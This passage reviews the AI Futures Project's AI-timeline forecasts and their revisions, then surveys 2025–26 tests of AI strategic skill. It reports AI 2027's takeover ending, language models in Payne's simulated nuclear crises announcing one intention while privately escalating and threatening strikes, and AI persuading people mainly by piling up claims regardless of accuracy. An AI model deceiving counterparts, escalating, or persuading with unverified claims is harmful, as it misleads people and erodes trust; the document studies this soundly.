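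## The AI Futures Project's dated forecasts and their revisions

The AI Futures Project used METR's time horizons to forecast when coding would be automated, and added two other measures in August 2026. Unlike most forecasters, it publishes its reasons whenever it changes its dates. In December 2025 it moved its dates later, then in 2026 it moved them earlier three times.

### A story set in 2027

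*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. The company automates coding early in 2027, its AIs speed up AI research, and superintelligence follows within about a year. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps racing against China, and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, it slows down for a few months and switches to a safer way of building AI, which works.

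The 2027 date in *AI 2027* came from intuition. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalls that he wrote a first draft in early 2024, when former OpenAI researcher Kokotajlo's median for AGI was roughly 2027. Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps. By the time the story came out, his median had moved back to 2028. The group left the story set in 2027 because changing the date would have taken a lot of work, and all the authors still considered 2027 the most likely year or close to it.

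The group published numerical forecasts alongside the story. Lifland says the timing forecasts mainly explained the authors' reasoning and did not determine the plot. They therefore support 2027 less strongly than they would if the date had come from the model, though the authors say they would have rewritten the story if the model had made 2027 look implausible.

The later forecasts use several milestones. An automated coder (AC) exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The superhuman coder is a similar but somewhat more demanding milestone. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) must also match the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments.

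| Published | Milestone | Median | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Kokotajlo: 2028 | First timelines model and new evidence |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Lifland: 2030 | Model's date, moved later to allow for unknown mistakes |
| December 2025 | AC | Kokotajlo: late 2029; Lifland: mid-2032 | New model, in which AI speeds up research less before coding is automated |
| April 2026 | AC | Kokotajlo: mid-2028; Lifland: mid-2030 | Time horizons growing faster than expected |
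| August 2026 | AC | Kokotajlo: November 2027; Halstead: January 2029; Lifland: January 2030 | Two new ways of setting the threshold |
| November 2026 | SAR | All authors: probably 2027 | Mainly METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The November revision was larger than it looks because the milestone changed. A SAR has to do all of a company's coding, so it can't arrive before an AC. In August, Lifland's median for an AC was January 2030. Twelve weeks later he expected the harder milestone in 2027, so his date for automated coding must have moved at least two years earlier.

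### The mode and the median in the newspapers

When the December 2025 model came out, several newspapers reported that the group had postponed its forecast. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". In January the group published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* to correct what it called substantial errors.

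The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old mode, 2027, with the new model's date, which was closer to a median. The median usually falls later than the mode, so a forecaster who gave the mode one year and the median the next would seem to have postponed the event even if their forecast hadn't changed. The newspapers also attributed to Kokotajlo a date that the group's website had calculated from Lifland's inputs. The same post concedes that the group hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

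There had been a real delay, however. With Lifland's inputs, the old model dated the superhuman coder to January 2027 if growth in time horizons keeps speeding up, and to September 2028 if it doesn't. The new model gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project traces the five years between the first and last of these dates to four changes:

| Change to the model | Effect |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before coding is automated | About 2 years later |
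| New values for other inputs, mostly about time horizons | About 1 year later |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year later |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | About 1 year later |

The first change corrected two mistakes. The old model left out the increasing difficulty of finding software improvements, and a bug exaggerated how much AI would help researchers in the meantime. The group says these and other modelling improvements changed its views more than new evidence did.

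Lifland's median moved only about two years, from 2030 to mid-2032, and the later date was for a slightly easier milestone. He had set his 2030 median more than a year later than the date he got from the old model because he distrusted that model.

### How the model works

The model tracks effective compute, the quantity Cotra used, which combines the computing power spent on training with gains from better software. It projects computing power and the number of human researchers, uses these to estimate how quickly software will improve, and adds AI's own contribution as AI gets better.

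It then needs a threshold for the AC. The group originally set this by guessing how long a coding task an AI must be able to complete before it can replace a company's programmers, then calculating how much effective compute that would take. As AI helps more with coding, researchers can run experiments sooner, which improves the software and so raises effective compute. The speed of this loop depends partly on how much computing power is left for experiments.

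Getting from an AC to a SAR takes what the group calls research taste, the ability to pick promising directions and learn from the results. Once AI has taken over the research, an intelligence explosion would begin if each doubling of research speed took less time than the one before. In the December model's median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if AI's taste were the only thing improving. In 38% of the model's runs, the doublings got faster.

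In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added thresholds based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers. They prefer uplift because it is easier to say what uplift would amount to full automation than what time horizon would. A simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus one, the part that AI adds, doubles at a constant rate. If uplift is *u* today, the threshold is *U* and the doubling time is *d*, the wait is

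*t* = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimated that AI was doubling engineers' speed, that the added part was doubling every five months, and that an AC would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The added part must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives these dates:

| Input changed | Date for an AC |
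|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4, as in a survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.04, the low end of a METR study | Spring 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Threshold is 32, as in the full model | September 2028 |

Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as a lower bound because METR thought its study had attracted developers who expected little help from AI. The survey probably has the opposite bias. A trend is also hard to get from the surveys, because the earlier figure of 1.25 was a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the later figure of 4 was a geometric mean from another survey. Someone who trusted the surveys would expect an AC more than two years earlier than someone who trusted the study.

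Many of the model's inputs start from a measurement that the authors then adjust:

| Input | Measured or judged |
|---|---|
| Time horizon of current models | Measured by METR |
| Doubling time of the horizon | Measured, then adjusted by each author |
| Whether doublings get easier | Judged |
| Horizon an AC needs | Judged |
| Current coding uplift and its doubling time | Judged from surveys, a study and colleagues' opinions |
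| AI companies' current revenue | Measured |
| Revenue at which an AC exists | Judged |
| Future computing power and staff | Projected from past data, with judgement |
| Value of the best researchers' taste compared with a typical researcher's | Judged |
| How quickly AI's research taste improves | Judged, using past progress on other skills |

Forecast inputs that rest on judgment can change quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80%-success horizon an AC needed from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He and Lifland also shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively, a change that was closer to a response to new measurements.

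In August, the three ways of setting the threshold gave Kokotajlo almost the same date for an AC. He had chosen his inputs before working out the results, so the agreement made him slightly more confident. It is fairly weak evidence, because the authors may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges, and Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before settling on his.

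### One input that moves the date by 21 years

The AI Futures Project expects time horizons to grow faster than exponentially. An AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so if such an AI is coming, growth must eventually become faster than exponential. In the project's model, one parameter determines whether each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the last.

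Suppose the next doubling of the time horizon takes four months and an automated coder (AC) needs ten doublings. If every doubling takes equally long, the wait is 40 months. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, the wait is 26 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each takes 10% longer, the wait is 64 months. A few years of noisy measurements can't rule out any of these.

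Thomas Kwa, the METR researcher who led the original study of time horizons, found that changing this number could move the full model's date for an AC from 2028 to 2049. He thought the time horizon was too loosely defined to determine the number. Kokotajlo had seen a smaller effect in December, when switching to constant doublings moved his date five years later, to 2034. The date was 2030 if he also used the faster growth seen since 2024.

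In February 2026 Kwa offered an alternative, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It has eight parameters instead of 33 and doesn't use time horizons. Its central quantity is *f*, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People do the rest, and because they are slower they hold everything up, so human labour becomes 1/(1 − *f*) times as productive. Automating half the tasks doubles productivity, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. Software efficiency *S* then improves at the rate

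d*S*/d*t* = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ* × *S*^(1 − *β*),

where *L* is human labour, *C* is computing power, *α* and *ζ* set how much each contributes, and *β* sets how quickly improvements become harder to find. As effective compute (*C* × *S*) grows, *f* rises along an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it.

The forecast depends heavily on how steep that curve is. Kwa guessed that effective compute must grow between about 4.5-fold and 67-fold to raise automation from 50% to 73%. A rough calculation can start from 37.5% automation in January 2026, the middle of Kwa's range for that date, with effective compute growing 13-fold a year, his estimate of the pace at the time. Automation then reaches 99% in early 2029 with the steepest curve he considered, in autumn 2031 with the middle one and in spring 2034 with the shallowest. Kwa's full model, in which growth in computing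 power slows after 2029, has a median of 2032.

This model is much less sensitive to any one guess, but it still consists mostly of guesses. Kwa spent about 15 hours on it, called the inputs educated guesses and doubted that anyone could test it on past data, because AI automated little research before 2025. He also left out research taste, so 99% automation in his model isn't quite the same as a SAR. He concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hit a wall or people deliberately slowed it. But the models assume that progress won't hit a wall, so they can't show that it won't.

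### An acceleration the model had nearly ruled out

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a figure that high by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, which was the most aggressive.

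According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the revision, the group reconstructed the *AI 2027* scenario in its model and found the same acceleration there in about April 2027. On this measure, real progress was five months ahead of the scenario, which its authors had considered fast.

Other measures had shown real progress running behind the scenario. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and new data later raised this to about 75%. In August, AI's effect on research speed was further behind schedule than most of the other measures, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. This effect is unlikely to have gone from well behind schedule to five months ahead in one autumn, so much of the change must come from using METR's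 evidence instead of the group's own estimates.

The 1.7 is uncertain. It is about 1 plus 80% of the 0.9 by which Anthropic's rate of improvement had risen. If the rise were 0.4, as METR found when it included all developers' models, the same calculation would give 1.3, which would have been much less surprising under the model.

A forecaster who gives something a 4% chance shouldn't accept it because of one fairly good report. Suppose METR would arrive at an estimate this high 80% of the time if the true value were that high, and 10% of the time if it weren't. The probability would then rise from 4% to 25%, or to about 62% if METR made the mistake only 2% of the time. So anyone who treats the 1.7 as established must think either that METR is very unlikely to be wrong or that the original 4% was too low. The forecasters seem to accept the second explanation, since they looked for reasons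 why their model had failed, though they reached no firm conclusion.

They nevertheless used the model for one of their new forecasts, keeping only the runs that matched the 1.7. Other forecasts extended recent trends:

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Original model, using only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Straight line through recent gains in research taste | July or September 2027 |
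| Trend in how much each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds to research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Trend in staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

The February date deserves the least weight. It comes from very rare runs of a model with a known fault, and those runs may have matched the acceleration of 1.7 for the wrong reasons. When the runs also had to match a smaller acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later. The other methods avoid this problem, but most of them use evidence from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

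In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) doubts that AI's help explains most of the acceleration, despite initially endorsing METR's findings. Anthropic may also have given its researchers much more computing power for experiments, a possibility METR didn't rule out. According to a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the growth of that computing power would by itself speed up progress by a factor of about 1.24. Tadepalli thinks such an increase is very likely, because more productive researchers can make better use of computing power.

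Tadepalli also distrusts what staff say about their own productivity. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep its newest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their team's computing power. Tadepalli calculates from this that researchers work about 1.3 times as fast with the newest AI as with GPT-5.2, enough to speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. The comparison understates AI's total contribution because GPT-5.2 was already useful, but the implied speed-up is still far below the roughly 12-fold one that Anthropic's staff reported.

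### Good updating or an unreliable model

Large revisions can be reasonable when a forecaster is very uncertain. In August, Lifland gave an AC a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. Spreading the probability evenly between the first two dates implies about an 18% chance by the end of 2027. To move from 18% to 50%, he needed evidence that was about four and a half times as likely if an AC would arrive by then as if it wouldn't. An investigation by outsiders with access to a leading company's internal data could provide evidence that strong. Reaching 50% for a SAR takes stronger evidence, because the August forecast must have given it less than an 18% chance.

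In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he would move his forecasts earlier if benchmark trends kept up their pace or if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and that he would redo his estimates once there was a reliable trend in coding uplift. The April and August revisions followed this plan. He had thought it more likely than not that benchmark trends would slow within a year or two, but they sped up.

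The model's record is worse. Correcting its mistakes moved the date by years in December, and in November its predictions were badly wrong about the process it was built to represent, AI speeding up AI research. The largest correction in December reduced AI's effect on research before full automation, and METR's evidence suggests that the corrected effect was too small. The correction about diminishing returns was still right, because improvements do get harder to find, but fixing one error can make a model less accurate overall if that error had been offsetting others.

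The AI Futures Project had answered a similar charge in 2025, when a critic writing as titotal examined the first model, found several mistakes and advised people to make plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI. The group paid titotal $500. Its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* said that the group had never asked anyone to trust the model completely, and that the alternative was "vibes" alone, which it considered worse than vibes combined with a model.

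This is a good defence of building the model, and the revisions partly support it, because the public assumptions let Kwa find the input that mattered most and titotal find errors. Nobody can check a bare intuition that way. Although the group has mostly updated its forecasts well, its model has been unreliable. The reply doesn't show that the model can distinguish 2027 from 2032, and the model's record so far suggests that it can't.

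Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people revised their dates in November only because they had ignored what AI companies were already saying about their own progress. Mowshowitz still puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a deliberate slowdown.

The dates given since August also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government stepping in to slow it down. The group admits that its earlier forecasts were unclear about this. Its supporting documents implied that the dates allowed for such slowdowns, but some of its members had assumed there would be none. If governments or companies slow AI down, a missed date in 2027 won't show that the forecast was wrong.

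### From research to strategy

A SAR has to be better than people at AI research, but it could still be a poor negotiator. The group's milestone closest to strategic superiority is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. In November the authors gave it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Since AI research is one of those tasks, an author who gives TED-AI a 65% chance must give a SAR at least about the same chance, and so can't consider a long delay between the two likely.

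They reason that a SAR would quickly find ways to build AI with broader abilities. Mowshowitz agrees. But the AI Futures Project said in December that its model translates research ability into general ability only "very roughly", and METR's assessment measured nothing outside AI development. Tadepalli points out that people who expect a long wait for superintelligence usually doubt this step, because an AI company may struggle to collect data in other fields. The speedup in AI research gives them no reason to change that view.

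In the dock strike, the missing data would show how particular people respond to threats, concessions and broken promises over months. A SAR might need much less of this data than current AI does, since it could use better methods to learn more from the same records, but it couldn't make a real four-year contract expire sooner.

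## Direct tests of strategic skill in 2025 and 2026

Forecasts that start from AI research have to assume that better research will lead to better strategy. Researchers and armed forces also tested directly how good machines already were at strategy, several times in 2025 and 2026. None of the tests came close to a whole dock strike, but together they covered much of what makes one difficult: hidden information, moves that nobody has listed in advance, opponents who adapt and results that arrive late.

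### Hidden information

In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose language models on Colonel Blotto, an old problem in game theory. In the version they ran in autumn 2025, two candidates each divide 100 campaign trips among nine states without seeing the other's plan. Whoever makes more trips to a state wins it, and whoever wins more states wins the match.

A candidate who splits trips evenly makes about 11 to each state. That candidate loses to one who gives up one state and makes at least 12 trips to each of the others. The second candidate loses in turn to one who gives up two states. No plan beats every other, so players have to guess how far their opponents will take this reasoning.

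In the last of three tournaments, 207 plans from people and 207 from language models all played one another. People took the top ten places and won 4.63 states per match on average, against 4.37 for the models. The models tended to pick obvious numbers, and 85% of their allocations ended in 0, 1 or 2. The best human plans succeeded through more than luck, since one of them came first in two tournaments and fourth in the other.

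But some of the models were very small, which pulled the models' average down. The published scores imply that the average human plan earned about 238 points out of a possible 413. The leading models of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, GPT-5 and o3, averaged between 268 and 294, so they beat the typical entrant but lost to the best ones. The top human score was 357. The entrants were volunteers who had heard about the contest on YouTube and social media. Half were 23 or younger, and the main prize was a signed popular-science book. The human victory was therefore by keen amateurs over models that are now a year old.

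### Moves that nobody has listed

In September 2025 the US Air Force ran an experiment called DASH-3, which tested AI tools on planning how to combine aircraft, ships, jammers and tankers. There are more possible combinations than any rulebook could list. Six companies and an Air Force team supplied the tools, and the human planners came from the American, Canadian and British forces. The problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship.

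Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account, that people typically took about 19 minutes to produce their plans, and 48% of those plans were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and valid.

Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* explains that the human planners were at a disadvantage. Most had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved the sea, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. The organisers deliberately put the planners under stress and gave them about 20 pages of new material, much of which they forgot or misremembered. The developers of the best tool had cleaned up the data and rewritten the briefing so that their software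 could use it. It would also have been fairer to compare the best of the several tools with the best human team than with people in general.

The more basic problem is that the Air Force scored plans on whether they were viable. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a viable plan as one that could work given constraints such as fuel and the available forces. Such a plan can still lose, because the enemy is planning too. In the dock strike, a similar tool might take a minute to list every port that could accept the operator's ships, but the list wouldn't show which ports the union could persuade to refuse them.

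Producing options is also just one of 13 steps in the Air Force's planning process. One participant called some of the tools' plans "about 80% solutions". On a US Army War College podcast, Metcalf, Wilcox and Spahr (2026) concluded from wargames that AI excels at data and control but can't master the art of command. They may be right, but DASH-3 can't confirm this because it didn't measure command.

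Conversation is open in another way, since either side can say anything. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against much stronger human opponents than the Blotto and DASH-3 organisers did. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy questions they wanted to argue, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

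Members of the public rated their agreement with a policy before and after a text conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. The AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters another eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. This improved their results by about one point, which could be chance. The AI normally wrote almost 300 words at once, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the AI had to write at human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters.

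The AI seems to have won mainly by making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across both people and machines, the number of claims predicted how far opinion moved better than the number of accurate claims did.

In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, while the AI increased it by 21 pence.

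Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

This is the strongest result for AI in any of the tests, but the people the AI talked to weren't opponents. They had little to lose by changing their minds, and nobody was arguing the other side. A union negotiator who receives a page of claims can spend a week checking them with a lawyer, which removes much of the AI's speed advantage. Speed would matter more away from the bargaining table, for example if the operator wrote individually to thousands of dockworkers. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that experienced negotiators or politicians might do better than their debaters.

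### Opponents who adapt

Five years after doubting that AGI was near, Kenneth Payne had language models lead rival nuclear powers in simulated crises. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against itself.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted what the other would do. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which didn't have to match. The 30 possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the models remembered recent moves and major betrayals. Occasionally an "accident" made an action more violent than the model had chosen, and only that model was told it was an accident.

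The models used deception in ways that a human strategist would recognise. When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, which built trust. When they were higher, most of its moves went further than it had announced. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 held back and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight. In one of those games, Claude was far ahead with one turn left and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign that its resolve "may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

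Claude won all three of its open-ended games against GPT-5.2 and lost all three with a deadline. If the two models were equally good under both conditions, a complete reversal would happen by chance only about 3% of the time (2 × (½)⁶). This figure somewhat understates the role of luck, because the pattern was noticed only after the games were over. Payne also notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have caused the change. Even so, a model's overall win rate is a poor guide to how it will do under a deadline, and strikes have deadlines too, such as the day the strike fund runs out.

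No people played, so the games can't show how these models would do against an experienced diplomat. Payne cites an earlier study that compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. It found the models more aggressive, but that difference in style doesn't necessarily make them better players.

In Payne's simulation, eight of the 30 actions gave something up, from a minimal concession to complete surrender. No model chose any of them in any game, even when losing. The simulation always produced a winner, which may have discouraged compromise. Still, the result should worry anyone who wants a machine to negotiate, because a negotiator who never concedes anything won't reach a settlement, which is how labor strikes usually end.

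*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that games between language models teach us about language models, while the purpose of a wargame is to study human judgement. This is a good objection to using Payne's results to predict how human leaders would behave. It matters less for a forecast of machine strategy, which is about how the models themselves behave.

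The classic books on nuclear strategy dwell on threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to back down. Panda and Reddie suggest that the models learned this emphasis from their training texts, which would explain why they escalated. If so, some of their apparent strategic reasoning may be imitation of strategists' writing, and it could fail against an opponent who doesn't behave as the books describe. Researchers could test this with a contest against such an opponent, but not with games between models trained on the same books.

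*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) used a different game from Payne's and got different behaviour. The models could set their own goals and describe any move they liked, and the two countries found ways out of the crisis, even when one side received extra nuclear weapons. The models went to nuclear war only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in more than one way, so the cause of the different behaviour is uncertain. But if changing the instructions can lead models to nuclear war, the result of one simulated crisis is weak evidence of how they will behave in another.

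The US Marine Corps has organised a contest that, unlike these games, includes human opponents. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes online wargames with drone swarms and carrier strike groups, in which people play against a program from the company Strategy Robot. The Marine Corps says the program follows no script and adjusts its plans as the game develops. The tournament was due to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, and no results had appeared in its first days.

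The later rounds may be more informative than the early ones. It took time for an amateur to learn how to beat KataGo, and the Marine Corps is giving its players an AI tool for reviewing their games. A program that still wins in March, after people have spent months looking for its weaknesses, will have passed a harder test than one that wins in December. Much will also depend on who enters, since service members, government civilians and contractors could all apply. Because the simulation determines which moves are possible, a win for the machine would extend the Stratego result to a richer game, but it would not yet be a victory in open-ended strategy.

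### Results that arrive late

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) asked people and 19 language models to predict which of 30 American technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a website where the public helps to pay for new products. Investors often wait years to learn whether they backed the right company, but Kickstarter results come sooner. The projects had started after the models' training ended and were still raising money at the time, so no model could have memorised the results.

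The models and the human judges all worked from anonymous project summaries of about 500 words each. The models compared every pair of projects. A group of 346 managers split the same comparisons among themselves, and three investors with business-school training ranked all 30 projects on paper and on camera so that they couldn't use AI. The rank correlation in the table is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one.

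| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |

Gemini's lead over the managers is very unlikely to be luck, but its lead over the best investor is less certain. The *p*-value for that comparison is 0.063, so a gap this large would turn up about 6% of the time if the two were equally good. Gemini was also the best of 19 models, and the best of 19 is more likely to have been lucky than the best of three. Luck is a less likely explanation given that most versions of GPT-5 scored between 0.67 and 0.71. Their rankings were very similar, though, so together they are stronger evidence than one success but weaker than four or five independent ones.

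The people may have been weaker than their titles suggest. The three investors were current students or recent graduates, though they had worked in fields such as banking and venture capital. GPT-5 wrote the summaries, which left out the pictures and videos that a person might have learned most from. An investor would normally also want to meet the founders.

The tournament tested forecasting, which is part of strategy, but the projects couldn't respond to the forecasts. In a strike, by contrast, the union will change its plans if it learns the operator expects it to give in by week five. The tournament's results also came in within weeks, so it shows little about decisions that take four years to go wrong.

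### What nobody has tested against strong people

None of these tests involved bargaining among several parties. The nearest result is still Cicero's, from 2022, against members of an online Diplomacy league. This is how the evidence looks when the earlier games are included:

| Feature of strategy | Strongest people tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | Champions at poker and Stratego | Machines win |
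| Open moves | Debate champions and professional fundraisers, in text | AI wins, or ties at human speed |
| Opponents who adapt | Champions, within the rules of a game | Machines win; results from richer wargames due in 2027 |
| Several parties | Poker professionals and online Diplomacy players | Machines win; untested against professional negotiators |
| Results that arrive late | Three investors, over a few weeks | AI probably better; untested over years |

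A machine could do well on every row and still struggle with a strike, which combines all five features, each making the others harder to handle. For example, it takes longer to work out that an opponent is bluffing when the evidence arrives months later, and longer still if a third party might have caused it.

### Looking for a trend to extend

Time horizons are useful to forecasters because METR can measure each new model in much the same way, on a scale with no upper limit. GENSTRAT, a set of computer-generated betting games from Shadarevian and colleagues, is the best candidate for a similar measure of strategic skill. Its generator can keep producing new games for later models. Shadarevian and colleagues tested nine models in April and May 2026 and three more in September. The table shows seven of the twelve, with scores relative to the average of all twelve.

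| Model | Tested | Chips per game | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | +0.72 | 0.52 to 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | April–May | +0.64 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September | +0.63 | 0.42 to 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April–May | +0.63 | 0.56 to 0.70 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | +0.45 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | April–May | +0.45 | 0.34 to 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | April–May | +0.16 | 0.08 to 0.25 |

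Gemini improved clearly between versions 2.5 and 3.1, but the September models are hardly ahead of the spring ones. From the trend in the best scores, one might conclude that strategic skill had almost stopped improving.

The games are probably too easy for their results to show further progress, since the leading models already break even against perfect play in the solved ones. Mistake rates are more informative. In the hardest third of the games, the leading models as a group chose a faultless move 93% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra did so at least 98.6% of the time, making at most about a fifth as many mistakes. However, Shadarevian and colleagues could check only two of the 16 games in that third.

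Harder games would leave more room for improvement. On the eight hardest games, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.6 chips, against 3.3 across all the games. Comparing models over time would also need a fixed reference point, because a score relative to the average shifts whenever a new model joins. Keeping a few old models in every tournament would solve that, much as old chess programs stay on a rating list.

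But no people have played these games, so people and models can't be compared on one scale as they were in chess. A forecaster could extrapolate GENSTRAT's scores to +2 chips without knowing whether a good negotiator would score +0.5 or +5. Adding skilled human players would be fairly easy, since each game is short. Having the same players meet many times and remember earlier games would take more work, but it would make the games much closer to real strategy.

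A closer equivalent to the time horizon would be the length of contest at which an AI beats skilled people half the time. An AI might win most one-hour negotiations, half of those that last a week and very few that last a year. If the length at which it wins half grew steadily from model to model, forecasters could extend the trend as they do METR's. But telling a 70% win rate from a 50% one takes about 25 contests, which give a standard error of 10 percentage points. If each contest lasts a month, a single measurement takes about two years of skilled negotiators' time, and developers may have replaced the model before the contests end.

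### Does progress in software carry over to strategy?

Without a trend in strategy, forecasters have to use the trend in software or treat strategy as a separate problem. Csaszar and colleagues give three reasons to expect AI to be good at judging strategic questions. It can weigh more factors at once than a person can, its training data covers far more cases, and it is more consistent when given the same question twice. None of these advantages is specific to business, and all of them should grow as general models improve. The Kickstarter results fit this argument because general-purpose models did well at the task. The fall in mistakes with GPT-6 Astra fits it too, since that model is also much better at programming than its predecessors.

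Csaszar and colleagues also set out the opposing case. Some management scholars argue that good strategy comes from a new theory of what could work, and that a system trained on existing text can only recombine what it contains. Others stress that strategists often face situations where nobody knows the probabilities, or that they rely on knowledge they gained through practice and can't put into words. The Kickstarter tournament is weak evidence against all three objections, because the products were new and the models still judged them well. It doesn't fully refute the first, because ranking other people's ideas is easier than coming up with a good one.

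Comparisons between models give a more direct reason for doubt, because general ability is evidently a poor guide to how a model will do at any one strategic task. Claude models were among the best on most common benchmarks in late 2025 but ranked near the bottom of the language models on Kickstarter projects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 12th out of 26 in the Blotto tournament. Yet an older Claude model had the most wins in Payne's crises, and a newer one was the most persuasive AI that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. These results don't rule out a shared trend, since every model could be improving at all these tasks even though their ranking differs from task to task.

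GENSTRAT suggests where software progress might carry over and where it might not. The strongest models' lead over the weakest grew in games that reward planning several steps ahead, which programmers also have to do. It shrank in games where the best move depends on who the opponent is. When Shadarevian and colleagues told GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 what strategy an opponent would follow, both exploited it almost perfectly. When the models had to infer the strategy, they got only 81% and 71% of the way from the worst possible response to the best. Some of that shortfall was unavoidable, because even a perfect observer can learn very little about an opponent from a single deal. The experiment would have to run over many deals to show whether the models are bad at learning about opponents or had too little evidence to learn from.

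On this evidence, better general models will likely be better at the analytical parts of strategy, such as generating options, forecasting and building a case. In the dock strike, that would already give a large advantage to whichever side had the better model. There is much less evidence that better models will be better at learning how a particular opponent behaves over months, and nobody has measured whether that skill is improving nearly as fast as programming.

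A broken program doesn't get harder to repair as AI improves, but a human strategist can use AI to become harder to beat. If the union and the operator both upgrade to the same new model, each may plan far better and still win no more often. AI's progress in software could therefore carry over fully to strategy without changing who wins, unless one side refuses the help, can't afford it or lets its people overrule correct advice.

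## How to state the uncertainty of these forecasts

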